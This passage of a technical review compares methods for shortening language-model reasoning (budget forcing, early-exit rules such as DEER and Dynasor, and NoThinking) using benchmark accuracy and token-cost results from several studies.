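A bigger concern is that Su and colleagues describe a token limit but no step that closes the thinking and asks for an answer. If there was no such step, a trace that hit the limit scored zero whatever the model had worked out, and the experiment measured hard truncation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored exactly 0% with a tenth of their tokens, which is a result hard truncation would tend to produce. Direct answers are much less likely to be cut off because they have little reasoning to finish first. The "no reasoning" scores on AIME are also oddly high. On HMMT, another competition, GPT-5.1, Grok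 and DeepSeek scored only 3–10% without explicit reasoning, so the models may have seen some of the AIME answers in training or done some working despite the instruction.

To show that a partial trace misleads a model, an experiment has to force the model to answer from that trace and compare the result with its answer without a trace. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on more than 15,000 runs, covering seven models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 53.4% with no reasoning, 65.5% after 500 tokens and 71.7% after 1,500, so even very short partial traces helped on average. These results don't rule out harm on AIME, which doesn't list answer options, or harm to a particular model that the average hides. But they make it unlikely that cut traces mislead models in general, and *Broken Chains* doesn't provide good evidence that they do.

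### Where budget forcing works

The averages from Wang and colleagues show budget forcing at its best. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the seven models got 75.0% of the questions right, compared with 76.9% when they reasoned to the end, at an estimated 58% of the full price. At 1,500 tokens the price fell to 38%, but the effect on accuracy depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Forced at 1,500 tokens |
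|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| MedXpertQA (harder medical questions) | 48.9% | 47.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many fields) | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.3% | 72.9% |

Scores fell by about one point on medical questions and fifteen on graduate-level science, plausibly because many medical questions depend on recalling a fact, which may come early in a trace, while physics and chemistry questions often need a calculation. Differences in response length probably contribute too, since a response that finishes within the limit keeps its original answer.

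A limit means little without the natural length of the traces. These are the accuracies of Qwen3.5-4B with forced answers, as Zavidnyi and colleagues measured them, beside its mean response length when it could use up to about 64,000 tokens:

| Task | Mean length | 4K limit | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 11,150 | 60.3% | 66.8% | 75.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| AIME | 27,320 | 9.4% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 69.4% | 79.4% |
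| LiveCodeBench | 38,320 | 19.8% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 48.4% | 54.3% |

The 4K limit on GPQA-Diamond and the 8K limit on AIME are each roughly a third of the task's mean length, and accuracy with the 64K limit is almost identical on the two tasks. At the shorter limits, the model gets 60.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 21.7% on AIME. Guessing explains some of this gap, because a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, while an AIME answer can be any integer from 0 to 999. Even after subtracting 25 points from both GPQA-Diamond scores, the model keeps about 65% of its 64K accuracy there, compared with 27% on AIME.

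The mean length is also a poor guide to a safe limit. In the AIME row, the 32K limit is above the mean, but accuracy is still 10 points lower than at 64K. A third of the responses run past 32K, probably on the harder problems, where the extra reasoning is most likely to matter.

On easier mathematics problems, the limit can be lower before accuracy drops much. In *ThinkBit* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B solved 90.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, with up to about 32,000 tokens and no forced answers. Accuracy was 90.0% when an answer was forced at 16,000 thinking tokens, 82.4% at 4,000, and 74.2% at 1,000.

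Budget forcing can raise accuracy when a model has trouble stopping. The same paper tests a version of Qwen3-1.7B compressed to 0.78 GB, which often fails to finish its traces. It solved 27.8% of the problems when left to run and 41.4% when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens. The effect is much smaller in a model that usually finishes. Muennighoff and colleagues saw gains of a point or less on three benchmarks from a limit of around 30,000 tokens, which let their model give a best guess if it was stuck in a loop.

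A reasoning trace that ends naturally after 4,000 tokens differs from the first 4,000 tokens of a longer one. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled their model repeatedly on AIME until it produced a response under a given length. Accuracy rose as they lowered the limit, the opposite of what happens with budget forcing. On one problem they examined, the model took the right approach immediately in a response of under 4,000 tokens but backtracked a lot in one from the 8,000-token setting. They suspect that short responses tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start. Getting a response under 3,500 tokens took 655 attempts on average, too many for practical use. Training might teach a model to produce such responses on the first attempt.

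## Stopping when the model seems sure of its answer

Early exit sets a separate cutoff for each question while the model is still writing. A program periodically interrupts the thinking, asks the model for a trial answer, and ends the thinking if that answer seems settled. This may happen after a few hundred tokens on an easy question and never happen on a hard one. The hard part is judging from an unfinished trace whether the answer is settled.

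### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its trial answer. It works as follows:

1. Let the model think until it is about to change course. In the main version, the sign of this is the word "Wait".
2. Replace that word with a prompt for the final answer, ending with the opening of an answer box, so that the model writes a trial answer.
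3. Compute the model's confidence in the trial answer.
4. If the confidence is above 0.95, append the closing delimiter to the thinking so far and let the model write its solution.
5. Otherwise, delete the trial answer and let the model carry on from the point where it paused.

Because the program deletes failed trial answers, they can't influence the later reasoning. The confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

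C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and p_t is the highest probability the model gives to any token at position t. In these experiments the model always writes its most probable token, so p_t is the probability of the token it wrote.

In an invented example, the right answer to a question is 3/8, written as three tokens. At the first pause the model answers 5/8, with token probabilities of 0.60, 0.97 and 0.95. The cube root of their product (0.553) is 0.82, which is below the threshold, so the model keeps thinking. At the second pause it answers 3/8, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.98. The cube root of their product (0.873) is 0.956, just above the threshold, so DEER ends the thinking.

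This score depends on the length of the answer. One token with probability 0.60 beside two near-certain ones gives a confidence of 0.84. Beside nineteen near-certain ones it gives 0.97, so the answer passes even though the one token that may have mattered had a probability of only 0.60. This problem rarely arises when the answer is a number or an option letter, but it can when the answer is a program, because programs are long.

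Yang and colleagues show a real trace in which the model has to find the fourth corner of a parallelogram, given that its x-coordinate is above 7, and add up its coordinates. At the first pause, the model has found a corner that breaks this condition, and its trial answer gets a confidence of 0.73. At the second pause, it answers 10, with a confidence of 0.53. It then pairs the corners differently and gives the correct answer, 17, with a confidence of 0.9993.

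On MATH-500, DEER paused a 14-billion-parameter model whenever it wrote "Wait", which divided a typical trace into about 15 pieces of 260 tokens each. DEER ended 88% of the traces early, and 93% of those gave the right answer. When it paused at "Alternatively" instead, a typical trace had about five pieces, and DEER ended only 55% of the traces early.

Yang and colleagues found similar results for confidence thresholds between 0.90 and 0.97, while lower thresholds saved few extra tokens and sharply reduced accuracy. But confidence scores aren't comparable across models. One small Nvidia model had low confidence throughout, so the researchers lowered its threshold.

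Alibaba's Qwen3 models have the opposite problem and are overconfident, according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). The paper explains that DEER's original set-up also required the model to write the closing delimiter straight after the trial answer. On MATH-500, that second condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. This is plausible, since the model learned in training to write the delimiter when it was ready to answer.

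### How much DEER saves

Averaged over five benchmarks, DEER raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 64.2% to 69.2% with 61.5% of the tokens, and that of Qwen3-14B from 82.8% to 83.7% with 57.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to less overthinking, but some of the improvement probably comes from getting an answer before the token limit. They capped responses at 16,384 tokens and did not force the unmodified model to answer when it reached the cap. On GPQA-Diamond, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model averaged more than 10,000 tokens and scored 23.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of its traces must have ended without a usable answer. DEER stopped some of these early enough to get an answer and scored 31.3%.

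The token savings also look smaller when trial answers are counted. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, point out that DEER's developers leave these tokens out of the budgets they report. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* includes them and, on a somewhat different set of benchmarks, reports a 21.5% saving for DEER with the same 7-billion-parameter model. On GPQA-Diamond, DEER used 17% more tokens than full thinking. With the Nvidia model whose confidence tends to be low, it used more than four times as many tokens as full thinking, probably because the trial answers kept failing the check and the model had to write new ones.

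Neither study uses budget forcing as a baseline. The closest baseline in Yang and colleagues' comparison is a token limit stated in the prompt, which models tend not to follow. So these results show that DEER can shorten traces with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show whether it is more accurate than a plain cutoff at the same total number of tokens.

### Waiting for the answer to repeat

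Agreement rules ignore the probabilities and look for a trial answer that has stopped changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, force an answer at the end of each sentence and stop when the same answer comes up k times in a row. The Dynasor system, which Fu, Chen and colleagues describe in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), asks every 64 tokens or so. It appends "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, records what the model writes, and discards it. After trial answer number k, it computes

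C_k = (number of the last w trial answers that equal the latest one) / w

and stops the model if C_k reaches a threshold. If the last four trial answers are 12, 8, 8 and 8, then C_k is 3/4. A threshold of 0.75 would stop the model there, and a threshold of 1 would require at least one more 8. Trial answers that contain a word like "wait" or "hmm" don't count.

Fu and colleagues report savings of 11–29% on competition mathematics with no change in accuracy. They also offer a proof that stopping on stable answers is safe. The proof assumes that the model's answer distribution eventually settles and that the rule checks for long enough to detect this, but in practice nobody knows in advance how long that is.

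Liu and Wang's results show how much accuracy can fall when a rule stops the model too early. They first cut finished traces at every sentence to find the point after which the forced answer no longer changed, which is where slack begins. For a 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this point most often came about 80% of the way through the trace on MATH-500 and about 90% on AIME. Stopping there would save perhaps a fifth of the reasoning on a typical MATH-500 problem. Their agreement rule saved 75% of the tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. On AIME it saved 82%, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 13.3%. In most cases it must have stopped the model long before the slack began. The rule did better on factual questions that need little reasoning, where it saved 37% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4%.

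A stricter rule seems the obvious remedy. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 of them, varying how many trial answers the rule compares and what share must agree. They ran all of them on stored traces from two models on three mathematics benchmarks, with the criteria for accuracy and savings fixed in advance. On the problems set aside for choosing a rule, none met any of the three criteria. On a separate set used for exploration, 478 did, so an evaluator who had looked only at those problems could have reported a success. (Lorup avoided this with one of the agreement rules he tested on Qwen3.5-9B, by registering it in advance.)

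Comparing twelve successive trial answers still saved 32% of the tokens, but one stop in nine kept an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of those 216 stops, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In another 45, it would have changed one wrong answer to another, and in only 16 cases, it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Comparing 30 trial answers reduced that one-in-nine share to about 7%, but saved only 8% of the tokens.

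The likely reason is that the program makes the model give a trial answer even when the model hasn't worked one out, and the model may give the same placeholder each time. In one trace, the model gave 37 as its trial answer ten times in a row before finding the correct answer, 46. A rule that waited for three matching answers would have stopped it after 256 tokens. Mo and colleagues also asked the model for its answer in two different wordings at the same points in the same traces. The wording should make little difference if the model has already settled on an answer, but the two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16% in the final third.

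Agreement is stronger evidence for an answer in a vote, where each answer comes from a separate response, than among trial answers that all rest on the same reasoning.

DEER passed all three criteria in the same experiment. When each method saved 28% of tokens, counting those in trial answers, DEER lost 0.5 points of accuracy and the best agreement rule lost 6.0. At a 33% saving, the losses were 2.0 and 8.3 points. A model can repeat a placeholder many times while giving it a low probability, as may have happened with the 10 in the parallelogram trace, and a confidence score might detect this. DEER also requests a trial answer only when the model finishes a line of thought, while requests every 64 tokens often come in the middle of a calculation.

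### Training a separate module to stop the model

Some researchers train a small module to decide when to stop, without changing the reasoning model's weights. The base model still generates the trace up to that point, so these methods, like DEER, can only remove the trace's ending.

Liu and Wang describe one, Learn-to-Stop, in detail. They label each sentence in a set of finished traces 0 if it comes before the forced answer stops changing and 1 if it comes after, so the sentences labeled 1 are the slack. They then train a small recurrent network to predict the label from the reasoning model's internal activations. At run time, the program ends the thinking when the predicted probability passes a threshold. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model used 17% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 90%. That saving is close to the limit of about a fifth set by the slack, and the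 result is far better than the agreement rule's on the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues describe three other methods. Thought Calibration and OS-Pruner use lightweight classifiers that predict from the activations whether the model has enough to answer, and TERMINATOR uses a larger prediction module. None of them needs trial answers, so checking adds almost nothing to the token count. However, a predictor trained on one model's activations for one kind of problem may not work for another model or kind of problem.

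*Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes PUMA, which combines a trained module with the checks already described. A small text-comparison model flags steps that repeat the step before, and the program prompts for a trial answer only at those flags. It stops the reasoning if confidence in the answer is above 0.98 and the next flag produces the same answer with about the same confidence. Across five models, PUMA used 26% fewer tokens, counting those in the trial answers, without reducing average accuracy.

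### An independent audit

Most of these results come from the methods' developers, who each used their own models and settings. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods under common conditions, using five models and eight benchmarks. The models were Google's Gemma 4 E4B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, and R1-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made from a Qwen3 model. The benchmarks covered mathematics and science (AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro), programming (LiveCodeBench), and factual accuracy (HaluEval and TruthfulQA).

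The model generated one full trace per question, up to 32,000 tokens, and a program replayed it for every method. This took less compute than running each method separately, and it avoided chance differences between traces that would have made the methods harder to compare. At each point where any method would check whether to stop, the model produced a trial answer, which all the methods that needed one could share. Each method could use only the text up to that point. When a method's stopping rule was met, the program added the closing delimiter there and the model wrote a new final answer. A method stops at the same point in replay as it would live, as long as it doesn't alter the trace while it runs.

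As a reference, they included what they call an oracle. It forces an answer at each of several fixed token budgets, consults the answer key, and picks the smallest budget at which the answer was right. These are the average accuracies on mathematics and science:

| Model | Full thinking | DEER | PUMA | Answer Convergence | Dynasor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 70.1% |
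| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 74.1% | 70.9% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 51.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 72.1% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% | 85.8% |

DEER lost accuracy on all five models, by 1.7 points on Gemma and 11.6 on Qwen3.5-4B. Mo and colleagues measured a loss of only half a point, but they varied DEER's threshold to find its best settings and tested it only on mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues ran the training-free methods at their default settings, including on newer models for which nobody had tuned them. The two results are compatible if the default threshold is too low for the Qwen3.5 models, which seems likely given how overconfident Qwen3 was. A single run at a threshold of 0.95 is therefore not enough when using DEER as a baseline for a trained model.

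The trained modules did even worse. On Qwen3.5-9B, TERMINATOR scored 63.3% and Thought Calibration 51.9%, and on R1-Qwen3-8B TERMINATOR scored 28.6%. Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain both modules for these models on older competition problems, so their developers might have got better results. Statistical Early Exit, which uses measures of uncertainty during generation, preserved accuracy on every model, but its results barely differed from full thinking. Stopping when enough of the methods agreed gave 74.7% on Qwen3.5-9B, hardly better than DEER alone.

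To weigh accuracy against tokens, the audit multiplies the share of the oracle's improvement over a direct answer that the method achieves by the oracle's token count divided by the method's (capped at 1). Suppose a model's accuracy is 40% when it answers directly, the oracle's is 90%, and a method's is 75% with twice the oracle's tokens. The method achieves 35 of the 50 points of improvement, or 0.7, and its token ratio is 0.5, so its combined score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

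In mathematics and science, the best method for each model scored between 0.21 and 0.41. On LiveCodeBench, the best score was below 0.15 for every model except Gemma. DEER's score fell from 0.38 to 0.07 on gpt-oss-20b and from 0.19 to 0.03 on Qwen3.5-9B. Its accuracy on code was slightly higher than that of full thinking with gpt-oss-20b (52.8% against 51.0%) but lower with Qwen3.5-9B (44.5% against 53.0%). The oracle reached 62.4% with both models.

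DEER is poorly suited to code because programs start with boilerplate. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the first 20 tokens of the trial answer are imports and a function declaration, which the model can write with high confidence before it has any idea how to solve the problem. They therefore allowed trial answers five times as many tokens on code, but longer answers worsen the dilution described earlier. If 97 of 100 tokens are near-certain and the other three have a probability of just 0.3, the confidence is still 0.96.

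Results on factual questions were no better. With DEER, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 46.5%. The best efficiency score of any method was 0.044 with that model and 0.006 with Qwen3.5-9B.

The audit's accuracy tables have no row for budget forcing, though the oracle relies on it. The tables show how far the methods fall short of full thinking and of the oracle, but not whether the methods beat a fixed token limit that uses the same number of tokens on average.

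### Why no stopping rule can match the oracle

With Qwen3.5-9B, the oracle scored 7 points higher than full thinking in mathematics and science while using fewer tokens, and 15 points higher than DEER. Neither gap measures how much accuracy a better rule could recover.

The oracle has the answer key, and it uses it to choose among several forced answers after the model has given them. This lets it benefit from lucky guesses. Suppose the model has no idea about a four-option question and guesses afresh at each of six budgets. The chance that at least one guess is right is

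1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

Any rule without the answer key would score 25%, because nothing distinguishes the correct guess from the others. With two options, the oracle would score 98%. Real forced answers from one trace resemble each other more than random guesses do, so the true effect is smaller. The same effect makes pass@k higher than single-attempt accuracy.

The results fit this explanation. On the two factual benchmarks, which use multiple-choice or two-way questions, the oracle raised R1-Qwen3-8B from 54.0% to 73.0%, its largest lead over full thinking in any of the three areas. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their oracle isn't a strict upper limit either, because it tries only a fixed set of budgets and a method that stops between those budgets could occasionally beat it.

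A stopping rule could more realistically aim for the start of the slack. No rule can identify that point with certainty until the trace has ended, but a rule could get close to it without the answer key.

### Problems that accuracy doesn't show

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether models kept reasoning after a forced stop. Qwen3.5-4B did this the most, with the highest rate after the earliest stops and another increase near the end of the trace. Qwen3.5-9B and R1-Qwen3-8B did it mainly after early stops. Gemma's rate started at about 20% and fell almost to zero, and gpt-oss-20b hardly did it at all. The audit allowed 2,048 tokens for a final answer, so a model that resumed reasoning could have used them up before answering. This may explain some of Qwen3.5-4B's loss in accuracy.

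Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often later reasoning overturns a correct answer, since early exit can improve accuracy only by preventing this. Whenever one method stopped at a correct answer, they counted how many of the methods that stopped later on the same trace gave a wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was below 1% on AIME and 3.6% on MATH-500, but 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 1.4% on AIME to 20.6% on HaluEval.

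Some of these reversals are chance, because the model samples its final answer and may give a different one the next time. To separate chance from real harm, they chose stopping points at random, sampled eight answers at each, and compared the drops in accuracy with those expected from sampling noise alone if more reasoning never hurt. The observed drops were larger by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.6 in an especially strong case, gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. So harmful overthinking is real, but its effect in this test was small. For most of the methods, the most common failure was stopping too soon.

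In the last check, a separate model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored how well the remaining reasoning supported correct answers, on a scale from 10 to 100. On GPQA-Diamond, correct answers from gpt-oss-20b averaged 85.2 with full thinking and 18.9 points lower with DEER. DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's average by only 3.6 points on the same questions. On TruthfulQA, DEER lowered the average by 10 to 27 points, depending on the model. TERMINATOR lowered Qwen3.5-4B's average there by 73 points, leaving almost no justification for its answers.

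Full thinking doesn't always support its answer well either. Among outputs that scored below 50, the judge blamed missing steps in 36% of cases with full thinking and 39% with DEER, compared with 72% for TERMINATOR. The score covers only the visible text, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, but the loss still matters if anyone will read the reasoning to check the result. A model trained to be brief should be tested the same way, because it could also reach right answers while leaving out steps that a reader would need.

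## Telling the model to skip its thinking

NoThinking leaves out the reasoning trace. It is the easiest training-free method to run because it needs no token limit, threshold or trial answers. Whether it is a strong baseline depends on what the model writes in place of the trace.

### The prefilled block

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, researchers at Berkeley write the start of the model's response themselves. They put in the marker that opens the thinking block, the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the closing delimiter, and the model continues from there. (Some of their examples leave out "I think".)

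After the dummy thinking block, the model usually writes a step-by-step solution, as it normally does after real thinking. It has no trace to draw on, so it has to work out the steps as it writes them. NoThinking is in effect budget forcing with a limit of zero, but without the "Final Answer:" cue that would make the model answer at once.

One of the researchers' examples asks for xy, where x and y are both greater than 1 and log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. With ordinary thinking, the model used 6,099 tokens. It found xy = 25 fairly early, then tested x = 5, which failed, and spent much of the rest of the trace solving an equation numerically before returning to 25. After the dummy block, it used 373 tokens. It brought the exponents down to get log_x(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y). Since these logarithms are reciprocals, 10/x = 2y/5, so xy = 25.

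The prompts in that example differ too. The ordinary thinking prompt tells the model to think carefully and reason step by step, while the NoThinking prompt asks for the answer without any thinking process. A programming example has the same problem. Some of the effect may therefore come from the instruction, so an evaluator testing the dummy block should keep the prompt the same.

### Requests for brevity and off switches

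Asking a model to be brief leaves its thinking on and relies on the model to do less of it. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that asked for concise reasoning and stated a token limit. Traces became 12–17% shorter, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace on GPQA-Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. When the researchers stopped traces produced with this prompt and ordinary traces at the same point, accuracy did not differ consistently.

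An instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer worked better. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with thinking stopped at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of traces that ended with a right answer before the limit rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But the instruction also added 2.7 points on questions where the traces with and without it were both unfinished, so it seems to have brought some useful reasoning forward. At 2,048 tokens the gain was only 1.0 point, and its interval included zero. Adding such an instruction to budget forcing is easy and makes the baseline a little stronger at tight limits.

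Developers train hybrid models to respond with or without thinking, and the operator chooses through a setting in the prompt template. For Qwen3 models, the only difference can be an empty thinking block. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", describes its prompt template as byte-identical in both modes apart from that block. This looks just like NoThinking, except that the developers have trained the model to answer after an empty block.

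With other models, the official switch for turning thinking off changes more of the prompt than the thinking block. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models on images and video, compares the off setting with an empty thought added to the thinking prompt. The two prompts are identical for some models, but they differ by a line or a flag for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. For these three, the empty thought was 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than the off setting. Evaluators should therefore test the official switch, where a model has one, as well as the dummy block.

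"No thinking" can also refer to a mode that researchers have trained into a model themselves. For *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 600,000 responses with empty thinking blocks and as many with full ones. In the no-thinking mode, a 7-billion-parameter version still averaged 10,464 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so an empty thinking block doesn't guarantee a short response.

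### NoThinking at equal token cost

The Berkeley researchers mainly tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1. They used seven benchmarks: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023 (an easier American competition), the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems, MiniF2F and ProofNet, which the model has to prove in the formal language Lean.

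Without a token limit, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than ordinary thinking. It was about as accurate on the theorems, though the researchers leave open why, and less accurate on single attempts at most of the other benchmarks.

Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as the reasoning model but no special training in reasoning, did much worse than NoThinking on AIME, LiveCodeBench and the theorems. So the reasoning model keeps a good part of what it gained from its training even when its thinking block is empty. On AMC and OlympiadBench, however, Qwen-32B-Instruct came close to both normal thinking and NoThinking given enough samples.

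To compare the methods at similar token use, the researchers used budget forcing to cap ordinary thinking slightly below NoThinking's average length. On AMC 2023, at about 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary thinking 28.9%. NoThinking generally kept its lead up to about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500 ordinary thinking was more accurate on single attempts. On LiveCodeBench, however, ordinary thinking was ahead even at low budgets. The researchers think this is because the model wrote almost as much on that benchmark without a thinking block as with one.

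The large gap at 700 tokens is unsurprising, because a trace that would naturally run to thousands of tokens has often only reached a first attempt by then, while a written solution may be complete. The comparison also favours NoThinking slightly, because only ordinary thinking had a global limit. This advantage probably can't explain the 22-point gap, but it could matter near 3,000 tokens, where the methods are close.

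### Why more samples help NoThinking

NoThinking's lead grew with k in pass@k. Even at 3,500 tokens, where it trailed on single attempts, it was ahead from k = 2.

Pass@k depends on how a method's successes are spread across questions. Suppose one method always solves the first of two questions and never the second, while another solves each of them 40% of the time. The first method leads at pass@1, by 50% to 40%. At pass@8 it still has 50%, but the other has

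1 − 0.6⁸ = 98%

Capped thinking may behave somewhat like the first method. The trace almost always reaches the answer before the cap on an easy question but almost never does on a hard one, however many samples the model generates.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the variety of the answers. For each question they computed the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples that give the i-th distinct answer. Neither method had consistently more varied answers on average. They report that NoThinking's variety was more even across questions and suggest that this helps at high k. That holds for AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, but on OlympiadBench the standard deviation was 1.12 for both methods, so it can't be the whole explanation.

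Since pass@k needs an answer key, the researchers also tested ways to choose an answer without one. These are the AIME results with a limit of 3,500 tokens per response:

| Benchmark and method | At least one sample right | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Most confident sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, thinking | 73.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2024, NoThinking | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
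| AIME 2025, thinking | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025, NoThinking | 53.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

On AIME 2025, NoThinking's lead of almost 14 points shrinks to one problem out of 30 after a vote. The weighted vote gives more weight to responses with higher confidence, measured by how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. Picking the single most confident response worked poorly, especially with NoThinking.

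### With and without a verifier

A verifier is a program that checks whether a response is correct. The Lean compiler does this for Lean proofs, so one correct proof among several samples is enough, and pass@k becomes the accuracy a user would get.

The researchers compared one full thinking response per theorem with enough NoThinking samples to match its accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, NoThinking | Reduction in total tokens | Reduction in latency |
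|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 34.8% | 36.4% | 3.9 times | 6.5 times |
| ProofNet | 5.5% | 6.9% | 4.1 times | 7.2 times |

Latency here is the length of the longest response, in tokens. This is NoThinking's most convincing result because it reduces both latency and total tokens.

The best-known result without a verifier is on OlympiadBench, where a confidence-weighted vote over NoThinking responses of up to 3,000 tokens scored 55.8%. A single full thinking response scored 54.1% and had nine times the latency. The vote probably didn't save tokens. The researchers drew up to 16 samples per question on this benchmark, and each NoThinking response uses at best about a fifth of the tokens of a thinking one, so a vote over all 16 would use at least roughly three times as many tokens as the single thinking response.

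With the same 3,000-token limit and weighted vote as NoThinking, Thinking scored 58.5% on OlympiadBench, 2.7 points higher. It probably used more tokens, since thinking traces reach the limit more often. With a 2,000-token limit, Thinking scored 52.6%, below the 54.0% that NoThinking reached with a 1,800-token limit.

Voting isn't possible on LiveCodeBench because two correct programs rarely match exactly. The researchers used the most confident response instead, and NoThinking was less effective there.

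### The no-thinking scores in the 2026 audit

The audit by Nguyen and colleagues gives a much less favourable picture of answering without thinking. Each cell shows accuracy with no thinking, then with full thinking:

| Model | Mathematics and science | LiveCodeBench | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% / 59.0% | 27.8% / 41.5% | 52.5% / 55.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% / 82.4% | 38.5% / 51.0% | 53.6% / 61.1% |
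| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% / 80.2% | 25.4% / 42.4% | 52.4% / 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% / 82.1% | 35.6% / 53.0% | 58.7% / 63.5% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% / 74.9% | 19.1% / 38.2% | 49.4% / 54.0% |

This may not be the same intervention as NoThinking. Nguyen and colleagues call the condition "direct answer" and give no prompt, prefilled text or token count for it. They may have used a setting that turns thinking off, a dummy thinking block or a forced answer at zero tokens, and the method may have varied by model. For example, gpt-oss-20b has settings for low, medium and high effort, but no setting that turns reasoning off.

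Some of the scores look more like those of a model giving bare answers than one writing out solutions. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a relative of R1-Qwen3-8B, solves 87.0% of GSM8K with its thinking switched off and a cap of 256 tokens. If R1-Qwen3-8B had done as well on GSM8K in the audit, it would have averaged about 15% on the other four mathematics and science benchmarks, assuming all five count equally. That is implausibly low for a model writing out its solutions, given that two of the four are multiple-choice. Unreadable answers or responses that ran out of tokens could also explain the low scores.

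The gaps are also similar to those for answers known to be given without reasoning. Carlon and colleagues read Qwen3-14B's choice of option directly from its token probabilities, so it could not write out any reasoning first. It got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right this way and 76.8% with its full reasoning trace.

Even if the audit used NoThinking, its results wouldn't contradict the Berkeley ones. The audit compares no thinking with traces of up to 32,000 tokens, and in the Berkeley results NoThinking also trailed unlimited thinking on most benchmarks when the model had one attempt. The audit measures how much accuracy a model can lose without its thinking, but it doesn't compare NoThinking with a trace cut to the same length.

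### Where skipping is a serious baseline

Skipping works best when a short derivation is enough and the token budget is tight. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B scored 87.0% on GSM8K using an average of 147 tokens. In *The Coupling Tax*, ordinary thinking couldn't match that score even with twice the budget and tokens reserved for the answer. If a model trained with a length penalty uses 300 tokens per question on GSM8K, it therefore has to beat skipped thinking as well as truncated thinking. On competition mathematics, the Berkeley results suggest including NoThinking as a baseline whenever the trained model averages less than about 3,000 tokens. That threshold comes from a 2025 model and may differ for newer ones.

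Skipping thinking works well for formal proofs at larger budgets too, because the compiler can pick out the correct sample. On factual questions, the audit's direct answers were only 3 to 8 points less accurate than full thinking. With Qwen3.5-4B, they beat DEER by about 6 points.

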